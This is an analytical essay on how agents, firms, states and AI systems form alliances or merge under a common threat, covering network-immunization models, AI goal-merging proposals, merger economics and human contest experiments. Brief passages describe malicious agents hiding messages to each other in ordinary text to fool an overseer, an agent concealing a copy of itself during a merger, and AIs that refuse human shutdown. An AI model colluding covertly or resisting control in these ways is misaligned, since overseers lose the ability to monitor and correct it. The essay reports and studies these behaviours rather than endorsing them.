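In *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2015), each agent chooses its links and whether to buy immunity. An agent's payoff is the number of agents it can still reach after an attack, counting itself, minus what it spent on links and immunity. A destroyed agent reaches nobody. In the main version, the attacker destroys the largest connected group of vulnerable agents, choosing at random if several tie. Immune agents survive and stop the attack from spreading through them.

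Suppose ten agents can buy links and immunity at a cost of 2 each. If one agent buys immunity and the other nine each buy a link to it, the attacker can destroy only one of the nine. The immune agent nets 7 and the others net 6 on average. If all ten stay isolated and vulnerable, each nets 0.9 on average. In both cases, no agent gains by changing only its own choices. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, the same agents facing the same threat may end up with a joint defence or with none.

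The hub buys immunity out of self-interest, because without it the attack would destroy all ten agents. It would still buy immunity at a price of 5, but it would then net only 4, while the agents that depend on it would net 6. Each agent would therefore prefer that another be the hub. Agents in this model can link to one another without permission, so the hub can't turn the others away or charge them for its protection.

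Goyal and colleagues prove that an equilibrium network of n agents has at most 2n − 4 links when n is at least four. Without an attacker, an equilibrium network that connects everyone has n − 1 links, so the threat of attack adds at most n − 3 backup links. If links cost more than 1, every equilibrium with at least one link and one immune agent connects everyone. When the network is large and costs do not change with its size, total payoffs in such an equilibrium come close to the maximum possible without an attack.

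Agents may never reach such an equilibrium. When a designer draws the links and agents choose only whether to buy immunity, their separate choices can reduce total payoffs only so far below the best possible outcome. When agents also choose their links, there is no such limit, because they may all stay isolated. In simulations, Goyal and colleagues started 50 agents with many links and let them revise their choices in turn. At a price of 2 for both links and immunity, agents kept just about enough links to connect everyone. At a price of 10, they dropped every link. At a price of 6, some runs ended in isolation, while in others a few agents bought immunity and the rest reconnected through them. Early buyers of immunity tend to attract links. In another 200 simulations with 100 agents each, the agent with the most links was always immune, although on average only 23% of agents were.

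Goyal and colleagues also had 118 students play the game, with their payoffs as their grades for the assignment. The students could talk quietly in small groups and make non-binding promises. They built a network around two large immune hubs and one smaller one. In a simulation that started from this network, only 15 of the 118 agents changed their choices before it reached an equilibrium. The students' network still had two exposed groups of three, and the attacker would have destroyed one of them. Several students had arrived with a plan for everyone to form a circle, so the network was not simply a design they already had in mind.

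Agents can also end up connected in the version without an attacker, because each gains from reaching the others, so the attack doesn't explain why these groups exist. The threat gives agents a reason to buy immunity and to link through immune agents, but it can also break up a group that would otherwise have formed. The student experiment can't separate the effect of the threat from the benefit of being connected, because every student faced the same attacker.

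### The case against joining a group

A larger group can be a more attractive target. If all ten agents in the example are isolated and vulnerable, each has a 10% chance of being the target. If two of them link up without buying immunity, they become the largest vulnerable group and the attacker destroys them for certain. This assumes that the attacker looks for the largest group. If it instead picked a vulnerable agent at random, each member of the pair would face a 20% chance of destruction, because an attack on either kills both. Agents may form such links anyway. Goyal and colleagues cite a model by Blume and co-authors in which agents gain directly from each link and can't buy immunity. These agents form slightly more links than is safe, and infections spread widely.

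An infiltrator can also exploit the trust that makes a group useful. If each agent has a 2% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, a pair has a 4% chance of containing at least one compromised member, and a group of 20 has a 33% chance. If members install every patch they receive from one another, a single false patch can reach them all. Checking each patch reduces the danger but makes sharing slower and uses more resources. Watching members one at a time may not reveal an infiltrator. Schroeder de Witt describes two malicious agents that use a shared message board to deceive a user. Their posts look harmless to an overseer because the agents hide their messages to each other inside ordinary text.

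An attack that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others, whereas Kunreuther and Heal assume that direct breaches of B and C are independent. If every attack that breaches one unprotected agent also breaches the other, two unprotected agents lose an average of 40 each rather than 52. The loss is lower because an infection from C adds nothing when B has already suffered the same breach. If only B buys protection, it can still catch an infection from C. Buying protection alone is therefore worth 20 to B, down from 32. At a price of 36, moving from no protection to joint protection saves each agent 4, down from 16.

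Copies may not need an agreement, though. If B expects C to make the same choice, B only has to compare paying 36 with losing 40, so it buys protection without any message from C. A patch that one copy finds should also work for the other.

A common way to reduce the danger of shared weaknesses is to include different models in the group. How much this helps depends on the attack. Suppose an attacker tries one method against five agents, and the method has a 20% chance of working on any given model. Suppose also that if the agents run on five different models, the outcomes are independent.

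| | Five copies of one model | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents lost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 20% | 67% |
| Chance of losing at least three | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of losing all five | 20% | 0.03% |

Diversity makes a collapse of the whole group much less likely here, although it doesn't reduce the average loss. This helps if the group can work with a majority of its members, or if any survivor can restore the others. If one compromised member is enough to deceive the rest, diversity makes the group more vulnerable, because the attacker can succeed by compromising any of five different models. Diversity does reduce the average loss if the attacker can prepare a working attack against only one model, since that attack would compromise all five agents in a group of identical copies but only one in a group of five different models. Real models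 probably lie between these cases, since developers often train them on overlapping data and with similar methods.

### Shared defence by design

Developers already build systems in which several AI agents defend a network together. In the systems that Schroeder de Witt surveys, one agent typically plans the work and others find flaws, repair them or test the repairs. The agents share information because their developers assigned them to the same job, so these groups are not self-organised.

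*Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of cooperating agents in a simulated military convoy, where an automated vehicle follows one with a driver. An attacker hijacks a component inside the lead vehicle and sends false position messages to divert the convoy. The attack starts with a malicious insider and works because the vehicle's components don't verify one another's identity by default. In the harder version, the navigation unit also rejects any position too far from its current estimate, so one agent has to block the false messages and another has to reset the unit before it will accept correct ones. The agents defended the convoy successfully, but the attacker was scripted and did not adapt to them.

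Cheah and colleagues attached agents to particular components and trained them to protect the whole system. Some agents control single actions, such as blocking messages, and higher-level agents choose among those actions. Cheah and colleagues considered letting the agents exchange information as equals but decided against it because each agent would receive the others' information one time step late, and might already have made a bad choice by then. Developers would also have to train the agents for one particular group, which would make them harder to reuse elsewhere. Independently built agents that formed an alliance would face the same delays and would have to work with partners they had never trained with.

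## Merging into one agent, by choice or by force

A merger leaves only one decision-maker, so the agents no longer have to work with unfamiliar partners. No member can free ride or fight the others over the prize afterwards, which is why deciding as one beat an ordinary alliance in the three-agent contest. But each agent permanently gives up its own control, so it has to settle the merged agent's goals in advance.

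### Adding up two goals

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggests how two AIs could merge in *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about advanced AI. He compares AIs that want to cooperate to companies that want to do the same. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the managers of the larger company may not serve its owners faithfully. Two AIs could avoid both kinds of problem by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then handing over all their information and assets. They would only have to check its goal once, while building it, which Dai considers much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

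If this is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a *singleton*, a single decision-maker without rivals. AIs that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could each adopt the combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai notes that the merging might stop when two blocs remain, because no third party would be left to check.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, and each values a share of it in proportion to the share's size. A would win a fight 60% of the time, but fighting would destroy 30% of the prize. A therefore expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

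| | A's expected share | B's expected share | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Merge, divide by the odds of winning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Merge, split the savings equally | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |

Both agents do better under either merger. They both gain whenever A's share lies between 0.42 and 0.72, so they still have to bargain over A's exact share. A treaty that divided the prize would save the same 0.30, but each agent would have to trust the other to respect the division later. After a merger, neither agent still exists to break the agreement, so they don't need that trust.

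The 0.6 and 0.4 in this example are shares of the prize, and they would not work as weights in a sum of goals. An agent that maximised 0.6 times A's share plus 0.4 times B's would give A everything, since each unit would add more to the total if it went to A, and B would rather fight. With equal weights, the merged agent would be indifferent between all divisions. A and B would therefore have to write the division into the new agent's instructions, or draw lots so that the new agent adopts A's goal with probability 0.6 and B's with probability 0.4. Unequal weights produce a compromise if each further unit is worth less to its recipient than the last. If each agent's utility were the square root of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give A 69% of the prize and B 31%, and both would prefer that to fighting.

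Dai soon found a harder case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn at least 60% into staples, and neither gets anything from a smaller share. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they split the universe equally or devastate it in a war. An AI that maximised the sum of their goals would pursue whichever had the better chance of success, however small the difference, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. A coin toss would give each a fair chance, but under standard decision theory the merged AI has no reason to toss one, because a lottery cannot be worth more to it than the better of the two outcomes. The original AIs can avoid this problem by tossing the coin before they merge, provided the loser cannot then back out.

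### What the agents must verify and agree on

The proposal assumes that each agent can verify what the other wants. Language models have no explicit utility function that another agent could read and average with its own, and their behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt. Even agents with explicit utility functions could misstate them. Utility has no natural unit, so an agent could double its influence on the average by doubling every number it reported, unless the agents had first agreed on a common scale.

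The agents also need a way to commit to the merger, because until the handover is complete, either can hold back resources or hide a copy of itself that later takes up its old goal. They could build the new agent on a machine they both monitor and transfer their assets to it in stages, but it is hard to prove that no copy exists elsewhere. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't accept the same control, which could put the human-controlled AI at a competitive disadvantage. The post also argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on those laws for protection.

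Finally, the agents must roughly agree on who would win a fight. Suppose a fight would destroy 30% of the prize, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts its own at 0.7. A then expects to get 0.56 of the prize by fighting, and B expects 0.49. These add up to 1.05, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. With a 30% loss, an acceptable division exists only if the two estimated chances of winning add up to less than about 1.43.

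Disagreement about facts can prevent a merger even when nobody is threatening to fight. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, for an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected value of 1.35. That is less than the value of the dollar, so it would try neither. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

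In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a jointly owned machine should do when its two owners have different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the answer with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights on their utilities can produce this policy. The robot always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives all of it to the same person if her weight is outside that range.

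A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one party better off, by its own beliefs, without making another worse off by theirs. Critch and Russell prove that a merged agent with such a policy must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9, and Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice then counts nine times as much as Bob, so she gets the cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the agent maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their goals, as in an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

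The rule also helps in Dai's example. Each AI expects to gain more from a policy of trying both guesses and giving the contents to whichever AI guessed correctly than from a policy of trying neither. A similar bet could settle the dispute between A and B over who would win. If both trusted a simulation of the fight and agreed that its winner would take the whole prize, A would expect 0.8 and B would expect 0.7, far more than either expects from a real fight.

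Such bets make a merger more attractive beforehand but harder to sustain, since Bob will regret the deal if he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on the parties being willing to keep the agreement once the bets are settled. Their theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It describes the best policies for a joint agent but not how the parties would bargain over the starting weights.

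### The merger paradox

A merger can leave its members worse off when other agents stay outside it. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed this for firms under *Cournot competition*, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose three firms with equal costs sell the same product, and the margin between price and unit cost is 12 minus total output. Each firm produces 3, so the margin is 3 and each earns 9. If two of them merge, the two remaining firms each produce 4, the margin rises to 4, and each earns 16. The merged firm's two owners split its profit and get 8 each instead of 9, while the outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16.

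The merged firm loses money on the merger because the outsider produces more when the merged firm cuts its output. If the outsider kept producing 3, the merged firm would cut its output from 6 to 4.5 and earn 20.25, more than the 18 its two parts earned before. The outsider's increase brings the merged firm's earnings down to 16. The merged firm could still earn 18 if the outsider believed a promise to keep producing 6, but the outsider has no reason to believe it, because the merged firm would gain by breaking it.

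In *Losses from Merger* (1980), an earlier version of the work, Salant and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand and equal, constant unit costs, a merger lowers the merging firms' combined profit unless at least 80% of all firms join. With ten firms, at least nine must merge. A merger of every firm always raises their combined profit. In the example, all three firms together would earn 36, or 12 each. But a firm that expected the other two to merge without it would prefer to stay out and earn 16. Those two would lose by merging alone, so a merger that would benefit all three may never begin.

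The contest over processor time has a similar threshold. Two agents gain by merging when three are competing, but lose when four are, because their combined payoff then falls from 1/8 to 1/9.

Small cost savings can make a merger profitable despite the paradox. In the three-firm example, the merger pays if it lowers the merged firm's unit cost by more than about 0.36, which is 3% of the demand margin of 12. It also pays if it eliminates a fixed cost greater than 2, such as the cost of running a second head office. AI agents that merged might save by keeping one copy of their data or by no longer checking each other's work, but nobody seems to have measured such savings.

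The result also depends on how firms compete. Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, study firms that sell different products and choose prices instead of quantities. In their model, mergers of any size are profitable, and larger ones are more profitable, because outsiders respond to the merged firm's higher prices by raising their own. Suppose three firms have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus three times its own price plus the prices of the other two. Each earns 27. If two merge, each of their products earns 29.2, but the outsider earns 32.1, so each firm would still do better to let the other two merge. Even when firms choose quantities, the paradox depends on how demand responds to price. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a form of demand under which any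 group of firms gains by merging, even without cost savings.

The option of merging can also weaken an alliance. *Does the Potential to Merge Reduce Competition?* models firms that keep prices high through an unspoken agreement and punish cheating with a price war. If the firms can merge, they end the price war early, on terms that leave the punished firm better off than if the war had continued. The threat of a price war therefore deters cheating less, and firms compete harder before they merge. In this model, mergers happen only after collusion has failed.

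### Merging to avoid absorption

The difference between a voluntary merger and absorption is partly one of degree. When A and B merge to avoid a fight, B will accept any share above 0.28, because that is what it expects from fighting. If A were certain to win, B would accept almost anything, and its consent would mean little. The prospect of a merger can also start an arms race, because an agent can get better terms by strengthening itself before negotiating. If A raised its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, B would expect only 0.14 from a fight and might accept a much smaller share.

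B might instead merge with C so that A can no longer absorb either. *Eat or Be Eaten* (Gorton, Kahl and Rosen, 2006) models this choice for firms. Firm 1 is the largest of three firms and Firm 3 the smallest, and no firm can buy a larger one. A change in technology or regulation may soon make it profitable for Firm 1 to buy Firm 2. If Firm 2 buys Firm 3 first, it becomes larger than Firm 1 and can stay independent. Firm 2's owners would rather sell to Firm 1 at a premium, but its manager would then lose the benefits of running an independent firm.

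Suppose the three firms are worth 10, 8 and 4, the change has a 40% chance of happening, and Firm 2's manager owns 5% of the firm. If the change doesn't happen, any firm that another has bought becomes worthless. Buying Firm 3 then costs Firm 2 an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, even without a premium, but the manager bears only 0.12 of that. The manager also gives up a 40% chance of a 0.2 share in the premium from Firm 1, worth 0.08 on average, which brings the manager's expected loss to 0.2. In return, the manager avoids a 40% chance of losing control, so the purchase is worthwhile for the manager if staying in control is worth more than 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, even though the owners lose whether or not the change happens.

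Defensive purchases can spread, because each firm that grows too large to be bought leaves the others more exposed to takeover. Gorton and colleagues expect this mainly in industries where many firms are close in size to the largest. Where one firm dominates, smaller firms may instead merge to become more attractive to it and earn a premium when it buys them.

To test the theory, Gorton and colleagues examined US mergers from 1983 to 2003. They defined medium-sized firms as those with assets between 5% and 30% of those of the largest firm in their industry. Firms were more likely to acquire others when a larger share of the firms in their industry were medium-sized. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised the chance of an acquisition in a given year by 2.2 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that fear of takeover caused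 the purchases, because under the theory medium-sized firms also buy others to attract a buyer.

A study of US banks by Louis, which Gorton and colleagues summarise, comes closer. Banks that had been takeover targets and then bought other firms were less likely to be acquired than targets that bought nothing. They also paid higher premiums than other buyers, and their share prices did worse. The purchases seem to have reduced the threat of takeover, although the banks that could afford to buy may have been harder to acquire anyway. The comparison also doesn't show whether the same banks would have bought as much if nobody had targeted them.

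Evidence from firms with stronger takeover defences bears on that question. Carline and Gogineni (2021), in *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, find that these firms make fewer acquisitions, and that the ones they make are more likely to increase the firm's value. We should expect both results if some firms buy others to protect themselves, since a firm with strong defences has less need to do that. Carline and Gogineni instead explain the results by arguing that takeover defences reduce conflicts between managers and owners over risk.

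None of these studies measures how often threatened firms band together and how often they sell. In the model of Gorton and colleagues, Firm 2 stays independent by absorbing Firm 3 rather than joining it as an equal, and Firm 3's owners accept any offer that at least matches the firm's value.

Whether two target agents should merge with each other before dealing with a stronger one depends on whether their combined fighting power would exceed the sum of their separate powers. Suppose A has a strength of 0.6 and B and C have 0.2 each, each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and any merger divides the prize according to those chances. If all three merge at once, B gets 0.2. If B and C merge first and then negotiate with A, the pair gets 0.4, and B's half is again 0.2. B therefore has no reason to join C first, unless C's goal is closer to its own or A cannot be trusted.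 If fighting power is instead the square of strength, merging with C first raises B's share from 9% to 15%.

There seems to be no documented case of AI agents choosing to merge their goals, or of one agent resisting absorption by another. Developers sometimes combine trained models by averaging their parameters, but the developers make that decision, not the models. The agents that gave up their tasks in Anthropic's turf war remained separate agents.

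An experiment could let B fight A alone, ally with C, merge with C, or join A on stated terms. If B merged with C more often when A threatened to absorb it than when A was present but made no threat, the threat would explain part of the merging. The experimenters should also describe the merged agent as B's successor in some runs and as its replacement in others, because such labels strongly affected whether GPT-5.6 Sol accepted shutdown in Perrault and Wilder's experiment.

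## What people, firms and states do under a common threat

In the standard contest model, two equal players gain nothing by allying against a third if they split the prize and choose their efforts separately. Economists at the Max Planck Institute for Tax Law and Public Finance in Munich tested this prediction by having people play the contest for money.

### Who joins an alliance

In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) had 231 people, mostly students, play in groups of three for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. A computer regrouped the players after each round, which made it hard to build a reputation or return a favour. In 15 rounds, the computer decided whether players A and B would face player C as allies. In another 15, A and B voted on this, and a random draw settled any disagreement. Allies who won split the prize equally.

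In the model, A and B are indifferent between allying and standing alone, so Herbst and colleagues added a fee of 5 tokens. The fee applied to the alliance in about half the sessions and to standing alone in the rest. Players who cared only about money and expected others to play as the model predicts would always have voted to avoid the fee. But 63% voted for an alliance when standing alone carried the fee, and 49% still did when the alliance carried it.

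| | Model's prediction | Alliances the computer imposed | Alliances formed after a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each ally, in tokens | 25 | 52 | 63 |
| Chance that the alliance wins | 33% | 47% | 48% |
| Average payoff of each ally, in tokens | 50 | 47 | 40 |

Allies put in at least twice the predicted effort, so they free rode much less than the model implies. People overspend in most contest experiments, but the excess was smaller when A and B fought alone. When they did so in rounds that the computer imposed, each spent 136 tokens, compared with a prediction of 100.

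This overspending helps explain why people allied. If players who spent 136 tokens won a third of the time, they netted only about 14 on average, compared with 47 in an imposed alliance. The alliance worked partly as a truce between A and B. It did not protect them from C, who beat the alliances slightly more than half the time. If all three had fought alone as equals, C would have won a third of the time.

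The people who spent most when they fought alone were the least willing to ally. In the 2015 journal version, Herbst and colleagues explain that weakly motivated players gain by joining and free riding on strongly motivated ones, who therefore prefer to fight alone. Konrad and Morath's model of alliances with hidden strength makes a similar prediction. Spending within the alliances fits this explanation. Players who had voted against an alliance but ended up in one spent 87 tokens on average, while their partners, who had voted for it, spent 50. When both had voted for the alliance, each spent 59.

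Voting on the alliance also seems to have raised effort. With other factors held constant, allies spent about 10 tokens more after a vote than when the computer imposed the alliance, and about 5 more if both had voted for it. Herbst and colleagues suggest that choosing an alliance strengthens group feeling. The extra effort did not benefit the allies, because C also spent more against these alliances. However, one of the two statistical tests of C's response found no significant difference.

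C was present in every round, so the experiment cannot show whether a common rival made A and B more willing to ally. Testing that would require rounds without a third player, in which A and B could share a prize or fight over it.

### Whether allies stay together

The model also predicts that allies will never fight over a prize they can split. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) tested this with 282 people, who each played 24 rounds. The experimenters assigned A and B to an alliance, and after a victory each ally chose whether to split the prize or fight for all of it. If only one chose to fight, a fight followed 90% of the time.

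In the model, a fight is worth 112.5 tokens to each player, half of the 225 that an equal split would bring. In one version, a random draw after the victory decided who would get 70% and who would get 30%. Even the smaller share, 135 tokens, is worth more than a fight.

| Terms of the split | Allies who chose to fight | Winning alliances that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14% | 24% |
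| 70% and 30% | 33% | 55% |
| Equal, after a private statement of intent | 17% | 28% |
| Equal, after a public statement of intent | 14% | 25% |

Fighting was more wasteful than the model predicts. Former allies spent 165 tokens each on average, so at even odds a fight was worth only about 60 to each, less than half of the 135 that some players turned down to fight. Ke and colleagues suggest that people care about how much they get relative to their partner. The prospect of an unequal split had also weakened the alliance earlier, when each ally spent about 17 fewer tokens against C than under equal terms.

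Alliances broke up about as often with statements of intent as without them, although 89% of allies said they would split the prize when their partners could see the statements, and 81% said so when the statements were private. Announcing an intention to fight led the partner to spend about 31 fewer tokens against C. Breaking a promise carried no penalty here, unlike in the models where a country bears an "honor cost" for abandoning an ally.

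Fighting side by side did not make allies gentler with each other either. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), *Brothers in Arms* found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Allies also contributed less against the common rival when they expected to fight each other later. However, a 2010 draft by Ke and colleagues had found neither effect among 240 participants, only 24 of whom played as strangers. The evidence that fighting together makes allies harsher is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't make them kinder.

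### Defending together and attacking together

None of these players owned the prize before the contest. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, De Dreu and co-authors (2016) instead studied groups that defend what they already have against groups that try to take it. The 480 participants, all men, played in contests of three attackers against three defenders. Each player received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into his group's pool. If the attackers' pool was larger, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, all six players kept what they had not contributed. Contributions were lost in either case.

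According to the review *Political games of attack and defence*, defending groups in these experiments coordinate better than attacking groups, have less trouble with free riding, and identify more strongly with their group. Groups also invest less in attack than in defence, and attackers win only about 30% of the time. But game theory predicts this gap in investment even with one attacker and one defender, so the gap isn't evidence of solidarity.

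The rules may explain much of the defenders' better coordination. An attacker who contributes nothing keeps all 20 units whatever happens, but a defender who contributes nothing loses them if the defence fails. AI agents would face incentives similar to the defenders' if an attacker could wipe a whole server, and they could respond to those incentives without any loyalty to one another. If the attacker spared passive agents, those agents could free ride safely.

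The experimenters assigned people to these groups, so the results concern how well a threatened group works, not whether one forms. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* comes closer to isolating the effect of conflict. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which three people can help their group at a cost to themselves, and a version with two such groups in which each contribution also harms the other group. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found more cooperation in the version with conflict. Weisel and Zultan then varied whether the threat seemed to be aimed at the group or at individuals, expecting more cooperation when the group seemed to be the target. If that holds for AI agents, attacking them one at a time may produce less cooperation than attacking all of them together, even if the total damage is the same.

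Hardship can also turn groups against each other. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, groups became more aggressive towards each other when players faced a random risk of losing their money, in addition to any danger from the opposing group. People can also compete fiercely within their own group. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, people from 51 countries chose how much to invest in taking another person's money and in protecting their own. They invested more against members of their own group than against outsiders. Someone who favours group members when sharing may therefore still compete hard with them over resources.

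The best-known study of conflict between groups took place at a summer camp. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups. A tournament with prizes made the groups hostile, and bringing them together for meals and films didn't help. The staff then created problems that affected everyone, including a failure of the water supply, which they blamed on vandals. The hostility faded as the boys worked on these problems together. At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had tested a common enemy more directly by having two hostile groups form a joint team against outsiders. This reduced the hostility, but he didn't repeat it at Robbers Cave, partly because uniting groups against an outsider can create a larger conflict.

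Later critics questioned how much the staff had influenced the boys' behaviour. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a 1953 camp in New York State where the staff tried to provoke hostility between two groups. The boys, who had already made friends across the groups, largely resisted and began to suspect the staff, and Sherif abandoned the study. At Robbers Cave, he kept the groups apart from the start. That study also had no comparison camp without shared problems, so the hostility might have faded anyway. Robbers Cave is part of the history of the idea, but it does not reliably measure how strongly a common threat unites people.

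### Whether states balance or bandwagon

A threatened state can *balance* by allying with others against the threat, or *bandwagon* by siding with it. In the server example, C balances if it helps B against A and bandwagons if it joins A. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. He argued that states respond to threats rather than to power alone, so a strong neighbour with aggressive aims provokes more balancing than an equally strong state that is far away or seems peaceful. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states with no useful allies available.

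Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt missed cases of bandwagoning because he studied how states respond to threats. States often join the stronger side to share in its gains, as Italy did when it entered the Second World War alongside Germany in 1940. Similarly, C may join A because A can offer it B's processor time, even if A has never threatened C.

Balancing also looks less reliable over longer periods of history. William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) examined international systems over more than 2,000 years and found that balancing often failed to stop one state from dominating the rest, because potential allies free rode or could not agree in time. Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010) found that European great powers tended to ally against states with dominant armies but not against the leading sea powers, which posed less of a threat to their territory.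 This supports Walt's distinction between power and threat. An AI agent with far more computing power than its neighbours might likewise provoke no alliance if it had no access to their accounts.

Herbst and colleagues cite statistical studies, including work by Kimball, in which states formed more alliances when they had more rivals in common and when they were similar in power and political system. Such studies cannot easily show that the shared rivals caused the alliances. An alliance may itself create rivals, since if C joins B against A, A becomes C's enemy. States with similar governments may also share friends and enemies for other reasons.

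### Whether firms share warnings

Firms under cyber attack resemble B and C more closely than states do, because a warning stays useful to the firm that shares it. In *Sharing information on computer systems security*, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003) used a model to show that sharing information can let firms reach the same level of security at lower cost, but that each firm has an incentive to free ride on what the others share. Firms may lose much of the benefit unless they are rewarded for contributing.

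A simple free-riding model leaves out the harm that disclosure can do to the firm that reports. A firm that reports a breach may alarm its customers, invite lawsuits or reveal a weakness that another attacker could use. Suppose a warning would save each of nine other firms 10 units but cost the sender 15 in lost business. Sharing would save the others 90 units in total, yet the firm would keep quiet even if the warning took no effort to write. Anonymous reporting could remove most of this harm, but it would also make false warnings harder to trace.

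The United States has tried to lower these barriers. With government encouragement, industries began setting up information-sharing centres in the late 1990s. A 2015 law protected firms from some legal liability when they shared threat data. The Department of Homeland Security also runs a free automated exchange for technical signs of an attack, such as malicious network addresses. In 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of signs shared had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. Cyber attacks remained common in those years, so the threat alone did not sustain the exchange. The fall also shows that such a group can depend heavily on one contributor, much as the agents in Goyal and colleagues' network model depend on an immune hub.

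Governments encouraged or built many of these centres, so they are only partly self-organised. Their record is still relevant to AI agents that work for firms, because such an agent may inherit its owner's reasons for withholding information. If agent B's warning to agent C would reveal that B's owner had lost customer data, the owner may forbid B to send it, however much the two agents would gain.

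### What carries over to AI agents

The laboratory contests largely excluded the kinship, reputation and fear of death that affect how people act in real conflicts, since the players competed for small sums and changed partners every round. The players still formed alliances, spent more than the model predicts and rejected unequal splits at their own expense. These results probably reflect motives and habits they already had, such as a wish to win or to avoid getting less than a partner. An agent that only maximised its payoff would have no such motives. A language-model agent might behave more like the human players because it learned from human writing, but it might also have learned the textbook solution to the contest.

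The incentives that shape human groups apply to autonomous agents more reliably than the motives do. An agent that can keep its resources safe by staying passive has a reason to free ride, and one that expects to work hard has a reason to avoid partners that don't. Exact copies with the same instructions should largely stop sorting themselves by motivation, since they would all be equally motivated, but they could start again if their owners gave them different tasks or budgets.

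Reputation does much less for agents that are reset than for people and firms. An agent whose memory is erased after every task cannot return another agent's help or punish it for breaking a promise, unless a log or a third agent keeps the record. An agent with copies also has less reason to fear destruction, because an attack that destroys one instance may leave others running. It would then have less reason to contribute to a joint defence, though it might still defend its unfinished work.

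Training agents on a group reward could remove free riding more thoroughly than any promise did in these experiments. But the developers would then have chosen the group, so its cooperation under attack would not by itself be evidence that the agents had organised themselves.

Copying and resetting also make AI agents easier to study than states. An experimenter can rerun B and C from the same starting point without A's attack, whereas there is no way to test which side Italy would have taken in 1940 without Germany.

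## Simulations with simple and trained agents

A simulation shows which groups form under the rules its programmers wrote, not what real agents will do. If programmers make agents help any neighbour under attack, alliances will form, but we learn little about agents with other rules. A simulation is more informative if alliances form when the rules don't require them, or if agents don't form an alliance that would benefit them.

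### Sorting into two camps

In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett modelled states that sort themselves into two camps. Each state i has a size s_i, and each pair of states has a propensity p_ij, which is positive if the two tend to get along and negative if they tend to clash. The "energy" of a division into camps is

E = Σ s_i s_j p_ij d_ij,

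where the sum runs over all pairs, and d_ij is 0 for states in the same camp and 1 for states in opposite camps. Energy is low when friends are together and enemies apart. States move one at a time, each to get a better mix of friends and enemies. Every such move lowers E, so the process stops at a Nash-stable division.

Suppose A, B and C each have size 1. The propensity is −2 between A and each of the others, and −1 between B and C. Without A, B and C choose opposite camps. With A present, E is −4 if B and C share a camp against A, but −3 if either of them sides with A. A common enemy thus unites two states that would otherwise oppose each other, but only because the model allows just two camps. If each state could form its own camp, E would be −5 and B and C would not join together.

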